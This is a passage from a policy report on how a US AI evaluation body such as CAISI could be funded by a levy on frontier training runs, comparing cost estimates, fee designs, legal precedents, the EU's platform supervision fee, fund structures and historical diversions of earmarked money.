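### What an evaluation body costs

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. A limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An equipped version, at $84 million, would carry out all of CAISI's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP sorted those tasks into four groups, spoke to people at evaluation organizations and estimated the staff needed for each group. It priced a technical post at about $350,000 a year, a senior federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover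 the other costs of employment. It then added support staff and percentages for overhead, contracts and computing.

The table breaks down the $84 million. IFP publishes the first four amounts. The other four are approximations calculated from its total and percentages.

| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
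| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | about 13 |
| Overhead, at 10% of staff costs | about 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants, at 10% of staff and overhead | about 7 |
| Computing, at 8% of staff and overhead | about 5.5 |

Staff account for more than three-quarters of the total. Computing gets under $6 million, which looks low given the UK institute's warning that the most informative tests may be expensive. Even with five times as much for computing, the budget would be only about $107 million. IFP also assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so engineers can move on to other work. That seems optimistic when developers release stronger models every few months.

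Developers could fairly object to paying for all of this. The two budget lines for building and running evaluations, with a proportional share of support costs, come to about $62 million. The rest covers work that benefits the whole country, such as representing the US in international standards bodies.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a more ambitious plan from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+ that would test models, fund research on controlling them and warn the president directly in an emergency. CAISI+ would cost $67–155 million a year to run and have 80 to 150 technical staff. Of all staff, 40–60% would do research, 25–35% would do security work such as attacking models' safeguards, and the rest would handle policy and support.

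FAS adds a one-off setup cost of $155–275 million. The centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model. At roughly $40,000 each, even 512 chips would cost about $20 million, so most of the setup money presumably goes on security. Some tests require a full copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. FAS therefore wants a facility cut off from outside networks and built to the highest of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. It cites a warning from the consultancy Gladstone AI that no existing data centre or AI lab is secure enough. FAS also suggests using the Energy Department's laboratories at first, which could delay some of the expense.

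Britain plans to spend £60 million a year (about $80 million), which is close to IFP's estimate and within FAS's range. The British figure and IFP's estimate aren't fully independent, because IFP compared its estimates with the British institute's staffing. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure is a poor guide to what the US needs, because testing a model costs about the same in either country.

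The midpoints of FAS's ranges come to about $111 million a year for operations and, if a government spread the setup cost over five years, $43 million a year for setup. A fund that paid for all of this would need roughly $150 million a year, and one limited to testing could run on much less.

### A fixed rate or a cost-recovery fee

Legislators can write a rate into law, as Congress did for petrol, or have an agency divide each year's budget among the payers, as New York does with its assessment on large AI developers.

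Suppose the fund needs $150 million and ten training runs use 5 × 10^26 operations each. Each run exceeds a threshold of 10^26 by 4 × 10^26, so the total excess is 4 × 10^27 operations.

rate = budget ÷ total operations above the threshold

The rate is $3.75 per 10^20 operations, and each run owes $15 million. In the first year, writing the number into the law has the same effect as writing in the formula. The next table shows what happens when developers' plans change. The cost-recovery fee raises $150 million in every case.

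| What developers do | Fixed rate raises | Cost-recovery rate per 10^20 operations | Cost-recovery bill per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, as forecast | $150 million | $3.75 | $15 million |
| Five runs | $75 million | $7.50 | $30 million |
| Ten runs, each twice as large | $337.5 million | $1.67 | $15 million |
| Ten runs, one twice as large | $168.75 million | $3.33 | $30 million for the large run, $13.3 million for the others |

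Under a fixed rate, a developer knows the price before it starts training. But the fund's income depends on the industry's training plans, which are only loosely related to the cost of testing. If developers trained half as many models, the evaluator would have less work but would still have to pay for its permanent staff and secure building. If every run doubled in size, the evaluator would still have ten models to test but more than twice the money.

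Fixed rates also go out of date. Congress has not raised the federal petrol tax since 1993. FAS suggests authorizing CAISI+ for five years, with a Government Accountability Office review after three, and legislators could review a fixed rate on the same timetable.

With a cost-recovery fee, the payers bear the uncertainty instead. In the last row of the table, nine developers pay less because the tenth trained a bigger model. None of the ten could have calculated its bill until all of them had filed their returns.

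The bills would also reveal commercial secrets. Suppose only two developers remain above the threshold, and one pays $50 million for 4 × 10^26 operations above it. Since the budget is public, that developer can work out that its rival paid $100 million and therefore used 8 × 10^26 operations above the threshold. With ten payers, it would learn only the total for the other nine. Charging by revenue band would reveal much less.

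An agency that can bill others for whatever it spends has little reason to economise, while the payers have good reason to press for a small budget and weak tests. Someone other than the agency or the payers should therefore approve the budget before the agency sends out the bills.

### The charge compared with the cost of a run

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 280 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. If each chip-hour costs $2, the computing costs about $560 million, and a $15 million charge adds 2.7%. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, and if they halved the cost of the run, the charge would add a little over 5%. Developers also spend heavily on experiments, failed runs and salaries, so the charge is a smaller share of a new model's total cost.

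Few developers would shrink or move a run to avoid a charge of this size, and by Korinek and Lockwood's rule it would do little damage to the economy.

A cost-recovery fee could become much larger if developers left, since each departure raises the bills of those who stay and gives them more reason to leave too. With five runs, the charge would be more than 5% of the cost of each. A developer left alone above the threshold would owe the full $150 million, more than a quarter of the cost of its run, and could avoid the charge entirely by stopping at 10^26 operations.

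### Reserves and caps

A reserve protects the evaluator from a year of low revenue. An evaluator that spends three-quarters of its budget on staff can't halve its costs in a year without dismissing experts who were hard to recruit. In the example, a fixed rate raises only $75 million when five runs take place, so the fund would need $75 million of savings to cover the rest of its budget. It could build that reserve over five years by charging 10% more than it spends. One such year would use up the reserve, so a second in a row would leave the fund $75 million short.

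Legislators could reduce the need for a reserve by basing each developer's charge on its average computing over three years. If the number of runs fell from ten to five, first-year income would fall to $125 million instead of $75 million. However, developers would still be paying for their earlier computing for some time after they had cut back, and it might be hard to collect from a company that stopped training altogether.

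A cost-recovery fund needs a smaller reserve, mainly to cover late payments, disputed bills and companies that go bankrupt. In either case the law should cap the balance and lower the next year's bills once the fund reaches the cap, because a large idle balance tempts legislators looking for money.

A cap on each payer's bill stops a cost-recovery fee from driving developers away, but it can leave the fund short. If the law capped bills at $25 million in the five-run year, the fund would collect $125 million, $25 million less than it needs. All five developers would already be at the cap, so the law would have to name another source for the difference, such as the reserve or general revenue.

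A cap on the fund's total income protects the payers as a group from an agency whose budget keeps growing. If legislators set the cap in dollars, they should index it to costs, or inflation will gradually cut the amount of testing the fund can pay for.

### Who may set the rate in the United States

A US agency can charge fees only if a statute allows it. A general law of 1952 lets agencies charge people for a service or benefit they receive. In 1974, in *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the Supreme Court read that law narrowly to avoid concluding that Congress had given agencies the power to tax. CAISI might be able to charge a developer for a test the developer requested. It probably couldn't use the 1952 law to bill the whole industry for monitoring, which mainly benefits the public, so a levy would need its own act of Congress.

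Whether the charge is a tax or a fee affects how easily a legislature can pass it. In California, for example, a tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, but a charge that covers only the reasonable cost of inspections and audits does not. A charge for testing could qualify as a fee there if it stayed close to the cost of the testing, but it would look more like a tax if it also paid for general research.

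The distinction doesn't matter when the question is whether Congress may let an agency set the rate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a levy for which Congress had set neither a rate nor a limit in dollars. Telephone companies and other carriers pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises communications for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses this formula:

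contribution factor = fund's projected expenses ÷ carriers' projected revenue

Each carrier pays its projected revenue multiplied by the factor. This is the same calculation as the cost-recovery rate in the example, with revenue in place of operations. The factor rose from under 6% in 2000 to 25.2% at the start of 2022, as subsidies grew and the revenue counted in the formula shrank.

Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the contributions were taxes, so Congress had to set a definite limit, such as a maximum amount or a fixed rate. The Court rejected this argument six to three. It had decided in 1989 that the same test applies to an agency's power to set a charge, whether the charge is a tax or a fee. Congress must provide an "intelligible principle", meaning that the law makes clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its authority ends. The majority added that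 requiring a number would produce absurd results, because a law with an enormous cap and no other guidance would pass while a law with strict conditions but no number would fail.

The law requires contributions to be "sufficient" for the subsidies. The Court read this as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may not collect more than the programme needs. This maximum constrains the FCC because the law also specifies who may receive subsidies and what sort of services qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* explains that the FCC's defence also relied on the law specifying who must pay.

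On this reasoning, Congress could tell an agency to collect what is sufficient for testing frontier models and let it calculate the amount each year. The law should define which developers pay and what kinds of tests the money covers. It could let the tests change as models improve, since the Court accepted that subsidised services may evolve with technology. An instruction to collect whatever AI safety requires would be much easier to challenge, because it's hard to say what such a programme would exclude.

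The ruling also covers private administrators. A non-profit company estimates the Universal Service Fund's expenses and the carriers' revenue, but the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and sets the final factor. A private body could calculate an AI levy on the same terms. Courts would probably not let an industry association set binding charges for its members' competitors, because in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for the rest.

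### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The EU already charges large online platforms and search engines a fee to cover the cost of supervising them, and it has begun to include an AI service. The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission supervises them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method. The Commission estimates next year's costs and divides them among the services according to how many users each has and how many days of the year it counted as very large. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, or that of its group if the group publishes combined accounts. If the cap reduces one provider's bill, the others cover the difference in proportion to their own shares, and the Commission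 repeats the calculation until it has allocated the whole sum.

Providers pay by the end of the year before the money is needed, so the Commission starts each year with its budget already collected. It subtracts any surplus from a later bill, or adds any deficit.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of supervision in 2025 at €42.6 million, against a forecast of €58.2 million. The Commission recruited 80 people, but later than planned, and spent less than expected on computer systems and travel. It expects supervision to cost €58.5 million in 2027 but will charge €42.9 million after deducting the 2025 surplus of €15.7 million, according to its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026).

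The payers had in effect lent the Commission the surplus for about two years. A new AI evaluator would probably underspend too, because it would have to recruit scarce specialists. Its first bills should allow for slow hiring. It should also expect to pay more per person than the Commission, whose 270 planned posts for 2027 cost about €150,000 each on average, roughly half of IFP's figure.

The accounts also show spending that the fee doesn't cover. In 2025 the Commission spent another €3.6 million from the general EU budget on work such as monitoring national laws and writing policy guidance. An AI fund could likewise cover testing and leave general policy work to the general budget. Deciding what counts as supervision still takes some judgment. For example, the Commission paid €5 million of the 2025 fee money to the EU's intellectual property office for expertise on risks such as infringement.

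### The court cases over the fee

The fee has been in court almost since it began. The first bills, for 2023, depended on how many people used each service. The companies counted users in different ways and some claimed confidentiality, so the Commission made its own estimates with data from two market research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached a description of the method to each company's bill.

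TikTok sued over its 2023 bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a single method for every company, because only the services' relative sizes matter when they divide a fixed sum, and a common method treats them equally. But the court annulled the bill because the Commission had put the method in the wrong kind of legal document. The DSA required a delegated act, a general regulation on which the Commission must consult experts from the member states and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. On the same day, 10 September 2025, the court annulled the bills for Facebook and Instagram for the same reason, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

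The Commission kept the money for the time being because the court left the bills in force until the Commission corrects the mistake, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and it feared that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to do its work.

The Commission appealed, so the judgments did not become final. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in the Meta case to 20 November 2025, and the Commission's March 2026 report also lists an appeal in the TikTok case. In June 2026 the Commission was still calculating its estimates under the 2023 regulation.

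By March 2026 there were 11 cases over the fee, of which two concerned the 2023 bills, three the 2024 bills and six the 2025 bills. In the newest cases the companies object to the use of group-wide profits and to how users are counted, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). Some companies also argue that they should not be on the list of payers. Amazon and Zalando both lost such challenges in the General Court and have appealed (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

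The lawsuits haven't interrupted the Commission's income. Every provider paid its 2025 bill on time, for a total of €54.8 million. But the mistake was avoidable, and legislators could easily repeat it in an AI levy. The rules for counting training operations would determine how much each developer owes, just as the rules for counting users determine what each provider owes the Commission. Legislators should put the rules for counting training operations in the statute or require the agency to adopt them by formal regulation before it sends the first bill.

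The EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large services, as a search engine, on 31 August 2026. *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that the additional duties apply from the end of December, so the first full year's bill should come in 2027. The money will pay for supervision of matters such as illegal content and harm to minors, not for tests of whether a model could help build a weapon.

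OpenAI may owe little or nothing because the cap depends on net income. A loss-making company's share would pass to profitable providers such as Google and Meta. The same cap would suit an AI evaluation fund badly. A developer would need $30 billion of net income before it could owe $15 million, and the payers together would need at least $300 billion to raise $150 million. Specialised AI companies without profits would pay nothing for tests of their own models. A cap based on revenue would still protect small developers, but large loss-making ones would have to pay.

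## Choosing where the money is held and who can release it

After a developer pays its levy, someone has to hold the money and someone has to release it to the evaluators. The developer in the earlier example owed $15 million for one training run. The account that receives this money determines who can block its release or divert it.

### General revenue with a promise

A US agency must send the fees it collects to the general fund of the Treasury unless another law provides otherwise (Saturno 2022, *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*). This includes fees charged under the general fee law of 1952. If CAISI used that law to bill a developer for a test, the payment would go to the Treasury, and CAISI would have to pay for the test out of its own appropriation, leaving less money for other tests.

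A government can still promise, in a minister's speech or in the law that creates the levy, to spend an equal amount on evaluation. In the United States, several people can then block that money. Congress has to include evaluation in its annual appropriations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, releases the money in instalments, and the head of the department decides whatever the law leaves open. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes that the Impoundment Control Act limits the executive branch's ability to withhold money that Congress has approved. But the president may hold money for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel it. In 2025 the Trump administration made such a request for foreign aid weeks before the money expired, and the Supreme Court let it keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit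 continued.

This arrangement preserves public accountability because legislators weigh evaluation against every other use of the money each year, and voters can blame them for the choice. But it gives evaluators almost no protection, because a legislature can break the promise without repealing anything.

### A separate account that needs an annual appropriation

Congress can instead credit the levy to a special fund or a trust fund. According to the White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, the two do not differ in substance, and the choice of name is often arbitrary. For example, one life insurance fund for veterans is a trust fund, while another that works in much the same way is not.

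If the law also requires an annual appropriation, the money stays in the account until Congress releases it, and anyone who could block general revenue spending can block this spending too. The account still provides a public record of how much developers have paid and how much evaluators have received, so a shortfall is easy to see. Little accountability is lost, because Congress keeps its yearly review.

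The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a stricter rule for the fees it charges drug companies. It may collect and use them only if that year's appropriations act provides for the amount in advance (Lietzan 2023, *User Fee Programs*). If Congress fails to act, the FDA can neither collect nor spend the fees, though companies at least don't pay for reviews it has no permission to carry out.

### Why a fund balance is not stored cash

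According to ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, the Treasury mixes Social Security and Medicare revenue with its other receipts, spends whatever the programmes don't need on the government's other bills, and credits the trust funds with Treasury securities. Suppose an evaluation fund worked the same way, and developers paid in $150 million but Congress released $90 million. The remaining $60 million might help pay for other government spending, such as defence, and the fund would hold $60 million in securities.

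When Congress later lets evaluators spend that money, the Treasury has to redeem the securities, which it does by taxing, borrowing or cutting other spending. The securities are a real asset for the fund, and the White House describes them as "legal claims on the Treasury", similar to the securities that the public buys. Across the government as a whole, the fund's asset and the Treasury's debt cancel out, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) describes as the government "having a claim against itself". Federal trust funds had balances of about $6.3 trillion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in these securities.

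A balance therefore preserves evaluators' claim to the money but does not reduce the cost of spending it later. Releasing the $60 million would add $60 million to that year's deficit, so budget officials would have the same reason to resist it as any other spending.

Limits on total spending make the release even harder. Congress divides an overall sum among the subcommittees that write the annual spending bills. An appropriation from a full evaluation fund would normally count against that sum, just like an appropriation of income tax. The legislators who fund CAISI also fund NASA and the weather service, so they might have to cut $60 million from those agencies to release money that developers had already paid. Congress can avoid this by authorizing the fee in the annual bill, as it does for the FDA. Saturno explains that budget rules treat such fees as negative spending, so the fee offsets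 the cost of the work.

### A standing appropriation

Congress can also write the permission to spend into the law that creates the levy. *Federal Fees, Fines, and Penalties* (2016), testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, gives the example of the National Park Service, which spends its fees without further action by Congress. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this type of funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, accepting that a law naming the source and purpose of the money counts as an appropriation.

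Money from a standing appropriation remains available unless somebody acts to stop it, so evaluators who have one could continue testing when Congress fails to pass its annual spending bills. When that happened in the autumn of 2025, much of the government shut down for 43 days. Standing appropriations also usually have no expiry date, so a president cannot cancel the money by withholding it until a deadline passes.

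GAO notes that Congress can still limit how much an agency spends in any year, even under a permanent authority. Congress often does this with a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill that has to pass anyway. A rider could let an evaluation fund collect $150 million but spend only $100 million, leaving the other $50 million in the fund as securities. Congress has limited yearly spending from the Crime Victims Fund, which receives criminal fines, in much the same way.

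Legislators who create a standing appropriation thus give up the yearly funding decision but keep the power to intervene. GAO's *Permanent Funding Authorities* distinguishes control over how much money comes in, what it pays for and who approves the budget. Congress could release AI evaluation money automatically but still list its permitted uses and have a separate body approve the budget.

### Fees the agency keeps

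Congress can let one agency charge developers and credit the payments directly to its own spending account. The US immigration service handles the extra fee it charges for faster decisions this way, and uses the money to pay for the faster service. With the same authority, CAISI could spend a developer's payment on a test soon after receiving it. The commerce secretary and OMB could still interfere, because CAISI would remain part of the executive branch.

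Letting the agency that charges the fees also spend them is quick, but Lietzan suggests that legislators may have less incentive to examine fee-funded spending. GAO found that the agriculture department's inspection service, the consumer bureau and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had all set targets for their reserves without analysing the costs and risks the reserves were supposed to cover. All three had corrected this by July 2017, after GAO recommended it.

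Legislators can recover some control by narrowing what the fees may pay for. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) warns that narrow limits make it harder for an agency to move money when needs change. This is a serious drawback for AI evaluation, because a detailed list of tests could be out of date within a year or two.

### A body that collects its own fee

The PCAOB, which inspects company auditors, doesn't need an appropriation from Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the PCAOB's budget and its "accounting support fee". By law, the fee may not exceed the expenses that the budget allows the PCAOB to recover.

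The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the ten-month process for approving the 2026 budget. In March 2025 the board told the SEC its plans, and the SEC replied with budget guidance. The SEC commented on the board's preliminary budget on 26 November. The board adopted the final version on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. The budget is $362.1 million and the fee is $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest (SEC, 2026).

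The money companies pay goes to the board and then to inspectors' salaries without passing through an appropriations committee. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that companies that refuse to pay face legal action. The law also lets the board offer salaries comparable to the private sector's, according to board member Kara Stein, quoted by Thomson Reuters. An AI evaluator would need this ability more than most bodies because it would compete with developers for the same engineers.

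The board does not depend on the appropriations committees, but it does depend on the SEC. Its 2026 budget is 9.4% lower than the previous year's, and its fee is 18.4% lower. The budget cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. Thomson Reuters attributes the reductions to SEC pressure. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it and called SEC supervision "a crucial check" on the board.

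An AI evaluator built on this model would be only as independent as its overseer. If the Commerce Department approved its budget, the administration that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments would also decide how much the evaluator could spend. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would offer more protection, although the SEC is one and still pushed through large cuts.

Federal spending limits also apply to money that companies have paid to the board. According to the SEC's order, OMB considers the board's budget subject to sequestration, the automatic cuts under the Budget Control Act of 2011. The board held back $22.8 million in 2025. In 2026 it must hold back 5.7% of its budget, or $20.6 million, but it may now use the money held back in 2025. The $2.2 million difference reduces the companies' bills. Sequestration therefore delays the withheld money by a year. If the same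 rate applied to a new $150 million evaluation fund, the fund would have about $8.6 million less to spend in its first year. In later years, the money released from the previous year would roughly offset the new cut.

Congress can abolish the board, but it needs more than a bare majority in the Senate. In 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill that would have moved the board's duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this provision broke the rules for such bills, so its supporters would have needed 60 votes to keep it in the bill.

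Legislators have no regular vote on what the board spends, so they rely on its reports. GAO found that the board had published its audited accounts as late as October of the following year, and the SEC has since set a deadline for publishing them.

### A private irrevocable trust

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta pays for it through a private trust. Most private trusts have a beneficiary who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. Delaware also allows trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person. Business Law Today (2019) explains that the state lets a founder divide the work among several trustees and change or remove some of their legal duties.

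In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, promised $130 million to run the Oversight Board for six years. The board later announced a further $150 million and said that the trust could use the contributions only for the trust's stated purpose.

The Oversight Board (2025) also publishes the trust deed, which shows how money reaches the board. A professional trust company holds the money. Three to six individual trustees, each earning $200,000 a year before adjustment for inflation, decide how much to release to a separate company that runs the board. Meta can't take its contributions back, and the deed doesn't require Meta's consent for these payments.

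Meta still has considerable power over the trust. The trustees can't amend the deed without Meta's consent. Meta appoints the individual trustees and may tell one to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one. Together, these periods cover half of a renewed three-year term. The twelve-month period was apparently six months until an amendment in December 2025. Meta may also swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, and it has no duty to contribute more money.

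The biggest weakness has turned out to be that Meta has no duty to contribute. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year to the Oversight Board for three years. In May 2026, according to Reuters, it added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, enough for about five months at the earlier rate. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, calls this "top-up" money and says it will go into the irrevocable trust. But Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reports that the board had received only half of its share for 2028 while talks about its future continued.

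Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta has told board members it may stop paying after 2028 and that staff expect more layoffs. Platformer's sources attribute the change to budget pressures and shifting priorities, though the board had sharply criticised Meta's new content rules in April 2025. Meta would have the same leverage whatever its motive, because an irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it.

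Meta also controls how far the trust can widen its purpose. Tolomia reports that the board wants to work with AI companies, which would require changes to the trust's legal documents, and that Meta has not moved forward with those changes.

A compulsory levy would not depend on goodwill. A legislature could require developers to pay a trust directly every year, and could give someone other than the developers the power to appoint trustees. Legislators could still repeal the levy, but they would probably face a lawsuit if they tried to seize what the trust already owned.

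The drawback of a trust is that voters would have almost no say over money that the law had forced companies to pay. The Oversight Board's trustees answer to a Delaware court and are bound by the trust deed, which excuses them from the usual rule that trustees must invest prudently. A trust for compulsory payments would need stricter terms, including public accounts and an outside audit.

### An endowment

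An endowment invests its capital and spends only the return, so it never needs a second contribution. The capital it needs is:

capital = annual budget ÷ share of the capital it spends each year

Many foundations and universities spend between 4% and 5% of their endowments each year. At 4%, an annual budget of $150 million would require an endowment of $3.75 billion. Ten developers splitting this equally would each owe $375 million, about two-thirds of the computing cost of a run in the earlier example. The narrower $62 million budget for building and running evaluations would require $1.55 billion.

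Developers could build up the capital gradually, but if they paid $150 million a year and the fund earned 4% above inflation, it would take about 18 years to reach $3.75 billion, even if it spent nothing in the meantime. For comparison, the two main contributions to the Oversight Board's trust came to $280 million. At 4%, that would provide about $11 million a year, roughly a third of what Meta promised in 2024. The trustees are allowed to spend the capital and have had to do so.

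The US government could not easily hold an endowment itself. Its trust funds generally have to buy Treasury securities, and the general fund pays the interest on them, so taxpayers would supply the evaluators' income. The White House mentions one rare exception, a railway workers' retirement trust that may buy shares.

A private foundation could invest more freely, but it shouldn't hold shares in the companies its evaluators test, because a bad test result that hurt a developer's share price would also reduce the evaluators' budget. The foundation would be especially likely to hold such shares if developers paid in stock, as some of the wealth-fund proposals would have them do.

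Once funded, a private endowment gives evaluators more security than any other arrangement. Neither the government nor the developers can threaten next year's budget, although a market crash can reduce it. It is also the least accountable arrangement. Trustees could keep paying for tests that nobody found useful, and legislators would never have to approve the spending again. A public endowment can keep annual oversight. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the capital of the state's oil fund, but legislators decide each year how to use the earnings. Evaluators under that rule would again depend on an annual vote.

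### The case for leaving legislators in control

Critics of self-funded agencies see the legislature's power over spending as one of the few effective checks on unelected officials. At a U.S. House hearing, Representative Mark Meadows said the president's 2017 budget showed agencies receiving $231.8 billion in fees and spending them without action by Congress. He complained that Congress had no clear account of the money. Lietzan puts total federal user fees at $571.6 billion in 2022, more than three times the total twenty years earlier.

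Kosar (2023) describes a congressional committee whose members disagreed about how much this matters. Some feared that agencies with their own income could ignore Congress. Another replied that Congress had let agencies collect the money but still directed how they used it. GAO's finding that Congress can limit any agency's spending in any year supports that reply.

The critics still have a point that self-funding makes it harder for Congress to cut off an agency's money. Under annual appropriations, either house can do this by refusing to approve the money. If the money flows automatically, both houses must pass a bill to stop it, and the president must sign the bill or two-thirds of each house must override a veto.

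Some legislators want to end self-funding. LegiScan's *US HB2368* (2023) summarises a bill that would have required an appropriation before any federal agency could use a fee, fine or settlement. The bill never got past committee. A law like this would make every standing arrangement for federal agencies annual again.

Lietzan adds that the difficulty of getting money from legislators may be a useful limit on agencies' growth. An agency that can turn to an industry for money may also take on programmes that suit the industry without considering who else is affected. ACUS, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work, advises Congress and agencies to consider how a fee might affect an agency's decisions before creating the fee.

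There are good reasons not to make an AI evaluator's funding permanent. Its staff would see companies' most valuable secrets, and their findings could delay a product or embarrass a government. A standing appropriation that expires after about five years would be a reasonable compromise. Evaluators could plan several years of work, and legislators would have to vote on whether the work was still worthwhile. Congress already renews the drug fee law every five years. Congress might miss the deadline, so the law should let the fund spend its reserve until Congress votes.

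The table compares the arrangements as they would work in the US.

| Arrangement | Who can withhold the money | Who can redirect it | What changing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General revenue with a promise | Either house of Congress, by not voting for it; the president, for a time | Congress, in any annual spending bill | Nothing, because the promise binds nobody |
| Special or trust fund with annual appropriation | Either house, by not voting for it; the president, for a time | Congress, by law | An ordinary law |
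| Fund with standing appropriation | Congress, by passing a limit; OMB, through automatic cuts | Congress, by law | An ordinary law, or a rider for one year |
| Fees the agency keeps | The agency's own leaders; Congress, by passing a limit; OMB, through automatic cuts | The agency, within its permitted uses; Congress, by law | An ordinary law, or a rider for one year |
| Body that collects its own fee | The overseer that approves its budget; OMB, through automatic cuts | The body, with the overseer's approval; Congress, by law | An ordinary law, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate |
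| Private trust like Meta's | The trustees; the company, by paying no more | The trustees, with the company's consent if the deed must change | An amendment that the trustees and the company both accept |
| Private endowment | The trustees | The trustees, within the terms of the deed | An amendment, if the deed allows one, or a court order |

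## How dedicated money gets diverted

Most diversion of dedicated money is legal. A legislature can override its own earmark with a later law, and the earmark often leaves officials free to hold the money back. Governments have diverted dedicated money in at least six ways, not counting substitution (when general funding falls as the earmarked money arrives).

| Route | Who takes it | What an observer would notice |
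|---|---|---|
| Sweep or loan to the general budget | Legislature | A transfer out of the fund with no work attached to it |
| Stretched purpose | Legislature or agency | New recipients, especially ones that general revenue used to support |
| Collecting without releasing | Legislature | A balance that grows while the work goes undone |
| Keeping the difference | Finance ministry | Receipts above the programme's budget year after year |
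| Cutting the cap or rate | Legislature | A lower number in the law and no smaller task |
| Refusing to request or release | President or agency head | Requests far below the legal maximum, then falling staff and output |

### Sweeps and loans

Most US states must balance their budgets every year, so a fund with a large balance is an obvious target in a recession. In 2008 ten eastern states began auctioning permits for the carbon dioxide that power stations emit, under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. New York's rules reserved its share of the proceeds for energy efficiency and clean energy. In December 2009 the legislature faced a mid-year deficit of about $3 billion and moved $90 million of the auction money into the general fund. New Jersey moved $65 million of its share the next year. New York had written its earmark into regulations, so an ordinary budget law could override it.

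In 2013 California instead borrowed $500 million from the proceeds of its carbon auctions, and it began repaying the money a year later. A loan leaves the fund with a claim on the general budget, so its programmes should get their money late rather than lose it. This protection depends on the law setting a repayment date and an interest rate. Without them, each new budget can postpone repayment until the loan is effectively a sweep.

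In the 1998 tobacco settlement, the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The settlement didn't require states to spend any of the money on health care or on preventing smoking, and they spent most of it on other things. Some sold their rights to future payments to fill holes in current budgets. People often cite this as the largest diversion of dedicated money, but where a state had passed no earmark of its own, spending the money on health was expected, not required.

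Congress has swept federal funds too. The Crime Victims Fund collects federal criminal fines and pays for services to victims. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 rescinded $1.5 billion of the fund's balance, meaning Congress cancelled the permission to spend that money.

Sweeps are the easiest form of diversion to spot, because the fund's accounts show a transfer that didn't pay for a grant, contract or salary. They also tend to happen when a fund has a large balance. The $75 million reserve that an evaluation fund might need for a bad year would look like spare money to a finance committee.

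### Stretching the purpose

A legislature can leave money in a dedicated fund but add to the list of things it pays for. The Crime Victims Fund, which Congress created in 1984, pays for victim compensation and supports local groups that help victims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fluctuating Balance of the Crime Victims Fund* (2025), Congress has added several uses since 2015. It gives $10 million a year to the Justice Department's inspector general for audits and reserves a share, now 5%, for tribal victim services. In every year from 2016 to 2025 except 2023, it also transferred money to the Office on Violence Against Women, which is also in the Justice Department.

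The tribal share plainly fits the fund's purpose, but the transfers to the Office on Violence Against Women fit it only partly. In 2018 the fund supplied that office's entire $492 million budget. The office's main grant programme sets aside at least 25% for police and another 25% for prosecutors, compared with 30% for victim services.

State grants for victim services absorb much of the cost, because the formula calculates them last. They get 47.5% of what is left after the other programmes are funded, plus anything the compensation programme doesn't need from its own share. An extra draw of $100 million therefore cuts these grants by $47.5 million to $95 million, depending on how much compensation victims claim that year.

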